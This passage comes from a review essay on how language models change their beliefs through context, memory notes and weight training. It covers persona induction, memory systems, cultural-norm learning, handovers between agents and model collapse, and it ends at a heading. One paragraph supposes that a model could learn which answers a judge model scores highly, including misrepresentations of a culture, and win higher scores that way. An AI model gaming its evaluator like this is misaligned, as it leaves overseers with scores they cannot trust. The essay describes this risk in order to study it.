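The speed of this change depended on what the model already knew. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds produced almost no change of character, even when researchers supplied 90 of them. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have to point to a figure well represented in the pretraining text. That would fit Xie and colleagues' account, in which examples mainly select among patterns the model already has.

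The researchers agreed that personas induced this way are "largely role-play" after a reader pointed out that Llama sometimes described the facts as a puzzle about someone else. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a deeper change by training a probe on models' internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They then had the models play historical characters such as Darwin. Prompts and biographical facts changed what the models asserted, but the probe still mostly classified the characters' outdated beliefs as false.

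Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the probe's reading for outdated beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by such beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 62% after a more intensive method of character training. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, so it can't establish what a model believes. But the results suggest that a model can switch its stated views after a few lines of context without much change in what it represents as true.

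### When updating makes predictions better

So far the changes have mostly been unwarranted or hard to judge, but Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, studied a case where an agent should update its beliefs. Their system, AutoDiscovery, proposes hypotheses about a data set and tests them by running code. It looks for surprises, meaning results that shift a model's belief in a hypothesis by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original version started from the same fixed beliefs each time, without using its earlier findings. If it had already discovered that income strongly predicts whether a bank approves a mortgage, a later finding that richer applicants get more approvals would still count as a surprise.

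The researchers had GPT-5-mini rate its belief in each hypothesis three times: with no memory, with earlier findings in its context, and after seeing the result of the test. If the earlier findings were useful, the second rating should be closer to the third than the first was. They did this for runs of 200 hypotheses in five subject areas, including archaeology and fertility.

Runs without memory contained 85.1 surprises on average. Giving the model the 25 most closely related findings reduced this by 31.8. The full history reduced it by 28.2, and Mem0, a memory system that extracts and organises key information, by 23.5. In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, the full history used more than eight times as many tokens as the 25 findings and left about 23 more surprises.

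Memory also introduced some mistakes, which the net reduction doesn't show. With 25 findings, about 46 of the original surprises disappeared from each run, but about 14 new ones appeared because the earlier findings had moved the model's belief away from where the result would take it. Counting only changes large enough to cross the 0.3 threshold, memory improved the model's predictions about three times as often as it worsened them.

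This measure of accuracy is limited because its standard is what GPT-5-mini believed after seeing the result, so a result that the model misread would distort the score. Experts in neuroscience and social science provided some independent support. They read hypotheses alongside five related earlier findings and changed their initial beliefs about half the time. They also judged that earlier findings helped predict 25% to 30% of the results that the system had counted as surprising.

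### Learning a culture's norms

People learn many social norms only by dealing with others, whereas scientific findings can be written down in a sentence. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested whether memory helps with these norms too. They built 1,264 social scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each one, a small model tries to get something, such as an agreement or a favour, from a character played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. The character grants it only if the small model follows the local norms without being told them. Gemma then scores the small model 1 if it followed the norms, 0 if it partly did and −1 if it broke them.

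The model could update one kind of memory during the conversation and the other only afterward. With the first, it inferred the character's beliefs, desires and intentions at every turn and could record them for later. With the second, it used the full transcript and its score to write general rules, such as presenting a business card with both hands. The six models had roughly 2 to 8 billion weights, and each went through 50 scenarios per culture three times. The table shows their average scores, which for the two kinds of memory include only the second and third sessions.

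| Model | No memory | Updates at every turn | Notes after each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Notes written after each session raised every model's score by 0.07 to 0.18 between the first session and the later ones. With turn-by-turn updates, only Qwen3-4B improved reliably, and only by 0.06. The gains from notes lasted through the end of testing. In a longer trial, Gemma 4 E4B rose from 0.21 in the first session to 0.35 in the fifth. Most of the improvement usually came by the second session, and a third session didn't consistently add to it.

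Liu and colleagues think that frequent updates amplify noise from individual remarks. That is plausible, but the two memories also differed in how they used feedback. The notes drew directly on the score, while the turn-by-turn memory probably relied more on the conversation. When the model repeated a scenario, it always received its notes from that same scenario, so some of the gain may come from remembering that situation. Notes still helped, though less directly, in scenarios the models had never seen, raising scores by 0.12 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B.

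In a small extra test, the researchers rewrote real norms into unfamiliar ones, such as paying respect to children in all situations, and hid the character's nationality so that existing knowledge of a culture wouldn't help. Notes raised Gemma 4 E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03 across 15 scenarios. The model could learn norms that its pretraining didn't favour, but it still broke them about as often as it followed them.

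Agents that wrote down the right norm didn't always follow it. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger and smaller models wrote notes that were about equally similar to the true norms, yet the larger Gemma model scored twice as high as the smaller one when using its notes. The notes for China were among the closest to the true norms, but scores there were among the lowest. New Zealand had the opposite pattern, perhaps because the models already behaved in ways that suit its norms. Similarity was measured with text embeddings, which mainly reflect a sentence's topic, so a note could be rated as similar and still get the norm wrong.

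The scores also depend on the judge. Two people checked 60 of Gemma's verdicts and accepted 55, or 92%. The rate for Qwen3-32B was 73%, so the researchers rejected it as a judge. Random errors at Gemma's rate would mostly make differences between methods harder to detect. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because the notes incorporate the judge's scores. A model could learn from the notes which answers Gemma scores highly, including answers that misrepresent a culture, and then earn higher scores by giving them.

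### Evidence that models have but don't use

The gap between inferring and acting is clearer in a simpler task. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models use the measurement units that a user is likely to know. A conversation might mention a French shop or phone number before the user asks for the temperature shown in a picture. The answer should be 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American.

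After one cue, the best models in each family identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost perfect. Their beliefs therefore changed quickly and accurately, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. They often failed to combine the country they had inferred from the conversation with what they knew from pretraining about the units used there. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap for the best ones, though smaller models still lagged.

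Agents that search the web can fail earlier, by finding a source and not reading it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended. In one example from August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said that he was, although Enrique Lores had replaced him in March.

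Such errors were uncommon overall. With search, the models answered 86% to 95% of direct questions correctly. When the researchers gave seven model set-ups the same search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time if a model had opened no page, and 1.3% if it had opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to read further, so this comparison alone doesn't show that reading prevents errors. A more direct test used claims about which club an athlete plays for. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the relevant page, and none when the page was in its context. With the page in context, Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

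Walters and colleagues then looked inside three models to see how the old and new answers competed. When Qwen3-8B failed, the new club was ahead in some of the later layers, but the old club overtook it just before the output. In Gemma, the old club stayed ahead throughout. One would expect this if a strong prior were overriding the evidence, but the prompts in this test also stated the old club as a fact, so the new page was competing with other text in the context as well as with the weights.

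### When a reason is withdrawn

Updating sometimes means removing evidence. In log odds, withdrawing a reason should remove only its term from the sum, so a conclusion with enough other support should survive. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a selection task. A model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the model chooses B. When the user then withdraws the statement about priority and asks again, B is still the right choice because B has the highest score.

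Ten open-weight models all answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. They often behaved as if losing a reason for B were a reason against B. Testing only the cases where the answer should change would make the models appear to update very well.

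Two sets of logic problems showed the same weakness, but in a task about tracking changing situations, the models did slightly worse when the answer should have changed. Reasoning briefly before the second answer raised accuracy on the simple task from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped by only about 3 percentage points on average across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on examples worked much better, but the improvement carried over only weakly to other kinds of problems.

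### How long the changes last

Clearing an agent's context and memory undoes the changes they caused, but within one conversation those changes may not fade at all. Temkit placed five one-sided verdicts at the start, at the end or spread throughout a run of 50, and the effect on the next verdict was the same. In Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, by contrast, models soon discounted older observations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured beliefs only immediately after each task, so the large shifts it found could be lasting or brief.

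Berczi and colleagues ran a stronger test, using context that contradicted what the model had learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, which stored the Hitler persona in its weights, and then put ordinary assistant answers in its context. These answers recovered 68% of the lost score for good values after two passes through the training data but only 14% after five, so more fine-tuning made the same kind of evidence much less effective.

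Persistence is harmful when the remembered facts have changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The researchers then asked the assistant directly whether the old fact still held, asked for help in a way that assumed it did (such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle he rides every day), or asked for something that depended on it (such as a commuting plan for the week).

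Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems, scoring 55.2% overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change in 92% of direct questions. It gave a suitable plan 71% of the time but rejected the false assumption only 30% of the time. When the change had to be inferred from something else, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69%, 55% and 14%. Some of the expected inferences are debatable. One scenario treats a scorpion in the user's boot as a sign that he no longer lives in Portland, although he might be on holiday.

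Adding a memory system did not help much. LightMem, the best of the five tested, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered 56% of those wrongly. When it stored a new remark, it usually found the old one too, yet it marked only 3.3% of the old entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked higher in the search.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides which old memories are still valid when new information arrives. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It answered 89% to 91% of direct questions correctly and rejected 75% to 78% of false assumptions. But it gave a suitable plan only 32% of the time when both remarks concerned the same fact and 43% when the change was indirect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than this without a memory system.

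## Can agents accumulate knowledge through context alone, or must it reach the weights?

One copy of a model can leave a file of notes for the next, much as people leave each other maps and recipes, so knowledge could build up over many agents without changing the weights. The alternative is to train the weights on what the agents have learned.

### A test for accumulation

Scores that rise from one generation of agents to the next are weak evidence of accumulation, because a single agent would also improve with that much practice. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, proposed a stricter test. Suppose that each of G generations gets T steps of experience. The last generation must earn more reward than one learner that has had all G × T steps to itself:

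R<sub>T</sub>(generation G) > R<sub>G·T</sub>(one learner).

For example, with five generations of 100,000 steps each, the fifth must beat a single learner with 500,000 steps. This is demanding because every generation starts from nothing and must spend some of its steps catching up.

Cook and colleagues ran the test on small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, not on language models. The experiments for two of the three tasks took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

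In the in-context version, the weights stay fixed after initial training, and an agent stores what it learns in its internal state, a memory that it updates as it acts. Each agent gets several attempts at an unfamiliar problem. It can always see the previous generation at work on the first attempt, but the chance of this falls steadily to zero by the last. With four attempts, the chances are 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. The agent must therefore work without help on the last attempt, which is the one the next generation watches.

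In the in-weights version, each generation lasts for a whole training run. Each new network starts with random weights and learns alongside trained agents from the previous generation, which it sees less and less often. Neither version rewards imitation itself, so agents copy only if doing so increases their reward.

The three tasks were to guess a hidden sequence of digits, to visit goals in the right order on a 7 × 7 grid while seeing only a 3 × 3 patch of it, and to find a short route through several cities without being able to see where they all were. Chains of generations beat the single learner on all three, whether learning took place in context or in the weights. For in-weights learning on the digit task, one round of inheritance was enough to beat a network that had trained for as long as five generations. The route task took two generations, and later ones added little. The in-context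 result for routes is less convincing because the single learner with the longer lifetime made no real progress in training, so the researchers could show only the one with the shorter lifetime.

The in-context agents first had to learn how to learn from others. No earlier generation existed yet, so Cook and colleagues used a teacher that could see the whole environment and deliberately made it err sometimes. In the digit task, agents accumulated less knowledge if their teacher had been too accurate, apparently because they had come to rely on it and explored too little. They also accumulated less if it had been too random, because they had never learned that watching others was useful. The grid task needed a more accurate teacher, though still an imperfect one.

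Part of the in-weights advantage may come from resetting the network rather than from inheritance. The single networks settled too early on habits from the start of training, and resetting just their last two layers improved them. Each new generation gets a complete reset. Still, resetting and inheritance together did better than either alone, so the previous generation's example also helped.

### What a handover loses

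*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) makes nearly the same comparison with language models, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. The agent isn't told these rules or its goal. In each life, it scores from 0 to 5 depending on how far it gets. The names in these worlds are invented words, so the agent can't rely on specific knowledge from pretraining.

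In one setup, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. The layout changed with every life, so only general rules were worth passing on. The limit left enough room for those rules, since every model averaged at least 4.6 when given a note of that length written by the worlds' designer.

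All six models did worse as a chain than as a single agent. Over the last four lives, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 as a single agent and 4.12 as a chain, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 2.52 and 1.94. After eight generations, the chains did only as well as a single agent does after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, so they failed Cook's criterion. They did learn, since an Astra agent with no note scored only 2.21.

Liu then changed what each agent received and what the writer of the note could see. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it lost the most in the chain.

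| What the next agent gets | Average score, lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, because one agent plays every life | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. The 300-character limit lowered it somewhat, but most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. These worlds exaggerate the effect because Liu picked them for their large losses. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer see the full record raised Sol's average from 3.77 to 4.16, compared with 4.41 for the single agent.

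The notes preserved knowledge well but rarely added to it. A rule stated correctly in one of Sol's notes was also correct in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only after several lives, and until then no single agent can explain the observations that support them. An agent leaves out observations it doesn't know are important, so nobody can compare them with later ones. In worlds that Sol could solve within two lives, it lost almost nothing in the chain.

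The loan chain described earlier avoided this problem because a learner could pass on everything she believed as an average and a count. An unfinished theory about a machine with dials and lamps can't be summarized so briefly. Longer notes helped, probably because they had room for raw observations. At 1,500 characters, they raised Sol's score on the ten worlds to 3.83. Telling the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

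Fresh GPT-6 Astra agents that received the full record scored 0.49 higher on the model's ten worlds than the single agent did. That would only just satisfy Cook's criterion, since the 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 1.00. Two other models showed no clear difference. A chain that passes on everything will also eventually fill its context window.

Liu based the design on an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, with each person playing two lives and leaving a message for the next. The chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But in the new worlds in Liu's design, a successor can't reuse an earlier route, and many of these worlds take more than one life to work out, so the two results don't show that people are better than agents at passing on knowledge.

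### Agents that share a written record

In other studies, agents built up shared text without a fixed task. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), three agents shared a text store for 100 cycles. The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next, and their only instructions were to explore, play and continue their work. A program gradually scrambled the letters in old entries and deleted each entry after about 16 cycles, so text could survive only if an agent copied or rewrote it.

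The agents invented places and characters, such as Aetheria and the Ghost-Orchard. Many names stayed in regular use for more than 20 cycles, and some for almost the whole run. Jones and Hauert separated out names that turned up in several runs, since those could reflect what the models tend to write anyway. The other names are good evidence that agents passed something on. But the study didn't measure performance or include a single agent for comparison, so it shows retention but not whether anything improved. It also had no run without decay, which would show whether the pressure to rewrite mattered.

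*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a harsher world, in which twenty agents started on a grid with scarce food and each lived for at most 100 steps. They could share or steal energy, have offspring and leave texts for others to read. All ran on the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose weights did not change. Claude models later read the logs and traced which texts had drawn on earlier ones. In one lineage, notes about first meetings led to proposals for collaboration, then an energy-sharing protocol, and finally a master plan that included other agents' maps of food.

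This looks like cumulative culture, but it didn't help the populations survive. They lasted 1,671 steps on average when agents could read each other's texts, and 2,251 when agents could write but not read what others had written. The researchers suggest that the agents who couldn't read lasted longer because they had less to process. Showing agents their last 20 steps instead of only the last one also shortened survival, to 755 steps. Each figure averages only five runs, and survival may be a poor measure of what the agents knew. Reading did seem to make agents more altruistic and less aggressive. The study can't show whether these populations met Cook's criterion, because it had no single long-lived agent to compare with the later generations.

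### When peers check the work

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) combines a shared memory with training. Four models with 1 to 4 billion weights solve mathematics problems independently. A solution survives only if the other three models judge it correct. The models then rank the surviving solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into the shared memory. After every 1,024 accepted solutions, each model trains on them.

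The models gained an average of 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points on four reasoning benchmarks. They scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than the best of six methods for training a model in isolation. Zhuang removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows average accuracy across the four models.

| Version of the system | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models before any of this training | 41.5% |
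| Complete system | 54.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without training on the results | 45.5% |
| Without peer checking | 37.8% |

Without peer checking, the models ended up worse than they began, presumably because they trained on each other's mistakes. With context alone and no change to the weights, they gained about 4 points, compared with 13 when context and training were combined.

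The comparison with isolated training comes closer to Cook's criterion than either of the shared-record studies. But the same four models stayed throughout, so this was a group learning together rather than a chain of generations. It is unclear whether one model would have done as well with the whole group's experience. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, because solutions are easier to check than opinions about whom to trust.

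### Moving knowledge into the weights

Zhuang's training step is a form of consolidation, the transfer of knowledge from memory into the weights. An agent first builds up notes or records of its attempts. A person or program selects the ones worth keeping, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model can work without them. Often the procedure trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Consolidated knowledge takes up no room in the context, and the agent can use it without finding the right note. But training takes more computation than saving a file, it can damage other abilities, and a mistake in the weights is much harder to find and delete than a mistake in a note.

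Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much context and weights each contribute when an agent works in one environment for a while. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of tasks in each of four settings: a code repository, a file system with apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it learned from them. It learned in context from full transcripts of earlier attempts, and in the weights through an adapter trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes an attempt more likely if it scored above its group's average. The table shows success rates with the context policy that did best overall, which kept at most one successful attempt per task.

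| Where the agent learns | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context gave most of the benefit. The extra 2.2 points from also training the weights are not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. But training the weights raised the mean under all four policies for choosing which transcripts to keep, by up to 6.3 points. It also did slightly better than context alone on the database, which had about twice as many tasks as the other settings. Training the weights might therefore matter more over a longer period, though the database also differed from the other settings in many ways.

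The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With old transcripts in its context, the agent looked up far less about the code, the apps and its surroundings, because it already had the information. But it also skipped checks that the new task required. On the last database task in one series, it submitted its answer without running any test queries in all 16 attempts, whereas the agent that had learned nothing always ran one. When training also updated its weights, the agent still made few lookups but went back to checking its work. On a task that involved requesting payments from three roommates, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with both kinds of learning. Facts about the setting seem easy to supply through context, but a habit such as checking may need training.

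The researchers also tried a more literal kind of consolidation. They showed a copy of the model a successful attempt, or feedback if there was none, and trained the original to make the same predictions without that help. Used alone, this method produced an average success rate of 27.1%, slightly below that of an agent that learned nothing. It seems to have taught the model to skip exploration, as if it still had the answer.

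### Training the context and the weights together

In that experiment, the context was a store of past attempts. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) instead improved the model's written instructions while training its weights. In each cycle, a second language model reads the first one's attempts, including error messages, and suggests better instructions. The system keeps four or eight versions that work well on different problems, then trains the model with all of them for six rounds of reinforcement learning.

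Tiwari and colleagues compared this combined method with reinforcement learning alone, mainly using Qwen3-8B. The combined method reached the same accuracy in a third as many training steps on two tasks, predicting a program's output and checking claims against several documents. In mathematics, it needed about 71% as many steps. The search for instructions takes extra computation, so the total saving is smaller. The combined method also seemed to have a higher limit on accuracy. Curves fitted to its results level off at 47.4% for program outputs, 49.2% for mathematics, and 25.0% for checking claims, compared with 43.0%, 46.4%, and 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone.

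The combined method also changed the model less. At equal accuracy, the model's word-by-word probabilities drifted up to 70% less from those of the base model, as measured by KL divergence. The instructions apparently held lessons that training would otherwise have written into the weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues similarly found that models pretrained with more context available stored less in their weights. This hurt those models when the context was missing, but with the combined method it kept the model better able to learn new things.

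To test that, Tiwari and colleagues took models already trained on mathematics and used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to check claims. The model previously trained with reinforcement learning alone fell to nearly 0% and stayed there. The one previously trained with the combined method learned almost as well as a model with no earlier training. In another test, the task changed every 200 steps. On the second task, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, while the combined method raised it by 21.3.

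The improved model still depended on its instructions. In the claim-checking task, it scored 21.2% with the trained weights and new instructions, 11.6% with the trained weights and original instructions, and 10.6% with the original weights and new instructions. Without the new instructions, it would therefore lose almost half its accuracy. In mathematics, nearly all of the gain was in the weights. Whether the knowledge is in the weights or the context depends on the task and the model, and an agent's performance with its notes doesn't reliably show how much it would retain without them.

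Tiwari and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the effect of its instructions, but its performance levelled off below that of the combined method. Mirtaheri and colleagues' literal consolidation also failed. Together, these results suggest that copying what context does into the weights is harder than it sounds.

### Are notes a substitute for learning?

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that notes cannot replace learning in the weights. They compare an agent's memory to a diary, whose owner has to find the right page to use a lesson they haven't absorbed. An agent that only takes notes starts every session with the same weights, however long it has worked, which they call the "frozen novice" problem. They also cite research showing that novices sort physics problems by surface features, such as whether they involve an inclined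 plane, while experts sort them by principles such as the conservation of energy. On this view, becoming an expert requires reorganising what one knows, which collecting more examples doesn't do.

They support the argument with a theorem about combining concepts. Suppose a job involves k concepts, and every pair of them has a correct result that follows from some rule. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the agent has stored the results for n of them. It gets stored pairs right. On a pair it hasn't stored, it has to work out the answer from stored examples, and its accuracy is at most a. Its overall accuracy is then at most

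n/N + (1 − n/N)a,

so to reach a target accuracy t it must store at least

n = N(t − a)/(1 − a)

pairs. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the agent gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90%, it has to store three quarters of them, or about 3,713. With 200 concepts it would need 14,925. A learner that picks up the rule itself needs a number of examples that depends on how complicated the rule is, which may grow much more slowly or not at all.

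Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem no longer applies if the model can infer the rule from a few examples in its context, because a is then already above the target. Pretraining affects whether a model can do this. Raventós and colleagues' networks could learn unfamiliar rules from a few examples after training on many tasks, but not after training on few. A note-taking agent with broad pretraining might therefore have little need to change its weights, while one with narrow pretraining might have to store nearly every case.

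The theorem also favors learning in the weights, because it compares a note-taker of limited ability with a learner perfectly suited to the task. Training a real language model may not produce such a learner. Xu and colleagues report no experiments of their own and describe the existing comparisons as mixed. Retrieval tends to work well for adding facts, while one study found that storing an agent's reflections in the weights worked better, especially on new types of question.

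### What the weights miss

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, show that learning in the weights also has a weakness. The title refers to old experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When they later needed food or water, they went straight to it, so they had learned where it was before that was useful. Language models are often bad at this kind of learning. A model that has learned from training that Plato taught Aristotle may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, although it answers easily if the original sentence is in its context.

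The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on about 20,000 such relations and nearly all of their reversals. The models learned to recall the original facts and to reverse a relation that was in their context, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training. A second test used codebooks, lists that pair each symbol with a code. Some pairs appeared in the lists but never in a coding exercise. The models could recite these pairs, and could use them when the list was in their context, but could not use them from memory.

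Lampinen and colleagues then gave other models a relevant training document and a few irrelevant ones during both training and testing. These models did very well on the missing reversals and codes. The same method helped agents in a maze find objects they had often passed but never had as a goal, though they still did far worse than with familiar goals. Training fits the weights to the questions it includes, but a stored episode keeps details nobody has asked about yet, which the model can use when a new question arises.

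However, the researchers chose the relevant document. A real agent has to find it, and the memory systems in Chao and colleagues' tests often ranked an outdated remark above its replacement. The models also had to learn how to use what they were given. Without training examples that showed a relation and its reversal side by side, retrieval raised accuracy on the missing reversals to only about 12%. So even learning through context relies on a skill that training has put in the weights. The same was true of Cook and colleagues' agents, which first needed a suitable teacher.

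Xu and colleagues reply that perfect retrieval is the case where a is close to 100%, so their theorem doesn't apply. That is fair, but it narrows the disagreement. They are right that an agent without its notes knows only what is in its weights, and Lampinen and colleagues are right that an experience can be more useful kept as a record than trained into the weights. The kind of record also matters. The experiments that favour context mostly supplied whole episodes, like the transcripts that Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed. A short summary has the same weakness as the weights, because its writer keeps only what seems relevant at the time. In Liu's chains, the notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from its history.

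### Training on a model's own output

Training can also link generations, with each model trained on text the previous one wrote. Over many rounds the text usually becomes less varied and loses rare forms, which researchers call model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat this as iterated learning, in which a chain of learners drifts towards the bias they share.

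The experiment ran for ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so every learner began with the same prior, as in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem.

The most informative measure was how systematically sentences expressed their meaning. In systematic text, sentences about similar events, such as giving a friend a book and giving a pupil a prize, have the same structure. The researchers measured how closely differences in meaning matched differences in structure, with higher scores for more systematic text. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, whereas collapse through simple decay should only have lowered it.

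Research on how languages evolve offers an explanation. Learners tend to simplify what they hear, which at first makes a language more regular. If nobody has to communicate with it, the simplification continues until the language can no longer express much. The early rise could also have come from removing errors in the original text, so Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with starting text that was already completely regular. The score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. Because the rise was very small, this control supports the later fall more clearly.

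This chain fails Cook's criterion badly, because its last generation is worse than its early ones. The researchers prevented the decline in systematic structure by filtering the text. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rated each passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether it could be summarised accurately. Keeping the best 70% of passages sustained the structure score, but keeping a random 70% did not. Training on other models' work therefore doesn't have to end in collapse, and Zhuang's models also improved only when their peers checked each solution. But in Guo and colleagues' experiment, the model that rated the text was stronger than the models that wrote it. It brought in information from outside the chain, much as real loans did for the learners who would otherwise have drifted back to their prior.

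## Where does the comparison with human cultural learning hold, and where does it fail?

A language model can resemble a person in some parts of cultural learning but not in others. The table matches each part with its nearest counterpart in a model. A "close" counterpart does much the same job, a "partial" one does some of it, and "missing" means an ordinary model has nothing that does the job.

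| Part | In people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited stock | Knowledge, norms and skills from earlier generations | The pretraining text | Close |
| Learner | A child with a body, needs and goals | A network that learns to predict text | Partial |
| Teacher | Adults who show, explain and correct | People and models that write or rate answers in post-training | Partial |
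| Selective copying | Following skilled or successful people | None, because developers choose the text | Missing |
| Personal experience | What happens to a person, and the memory of it | Context and agent memory | Partial |
| Transmission | Telling or showing others what one has found | None, unless someone builds a channel | Missing |
| Retention | Each generation learns the stock again | Saved weights | Close |

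The comparison is close for inherited knowledge, because models and people inherit largely the same stock. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that large models became possible only once the internet had put the products of writing, print and video into machine-readable form. The models' stock lacks whatever people don't write down. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how far apart to stand in conversation, a norm people follow without being able to state it. Text can also hide similarities between cultures. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite research in which the pictures people produced when imagining a concept revealed more about these similarities than text alone.

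Models retain knowledge better than people do. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the people who could build it died, but a model's saved weights don't decay, and anyone who has them can copy them exactly.

### Many cultures in one prior

A child grows up in one community or a few, while a pretraining corpus draws on thousands. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, argues that models flatten the differences between these communities. The term comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities and favours the highest, so common expressions crowd out rare ones. Farrell and colleagues raise a similar concern, that models tend to be less accurate about rare or new situations than about those common in their training text.

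Training on a mixture of cultures could give a model a vague starting belief that changes very quickly, because a mixture preserves differences between cultures that an average would lose. Suppose half the text comes from communities where 90% of strangers repay a loan, and half from communities where 10% do. With an empty context, an ideal predictor would put the chance of repayment at 50%. A single repaid loan would raise the probability that the community is a high-repayment one to 90%, and the forecast for the next loan there to 82%. A single unpaid loan would instead lower the forecast to 18%. A person who grew up in a high-repayment community and assumed that everywhere was like home would start at 90% and stay there.

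Real models don't always use what they infer in this way. In experiments by Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, models often worked out a user's country but still chose the wrong units of measurement.

The mixture is also a problem for Leibo and colleagues' theory of human behaviour. They accept that each person's history produces a slightly different network, but assume that adults who share a culture and a language differ little in familiar situations. They also assume that a model trained on a large enough cultural corpus can stand in for what those adults share. This second assumption is more plausible for a corpus from one society than for one drawn from the whole web.

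Developers could remove this difference by pretraining a model on one community's writing, much as Luo and colleagues did with English from before 1914, but this would work only for communities that have written a great deal. Mwesigwa also doubts that a data set can capture a culture at all, because practices change and depend on the situation, and a fixed description can easily become a stereotype.

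### Choosing whom to copy

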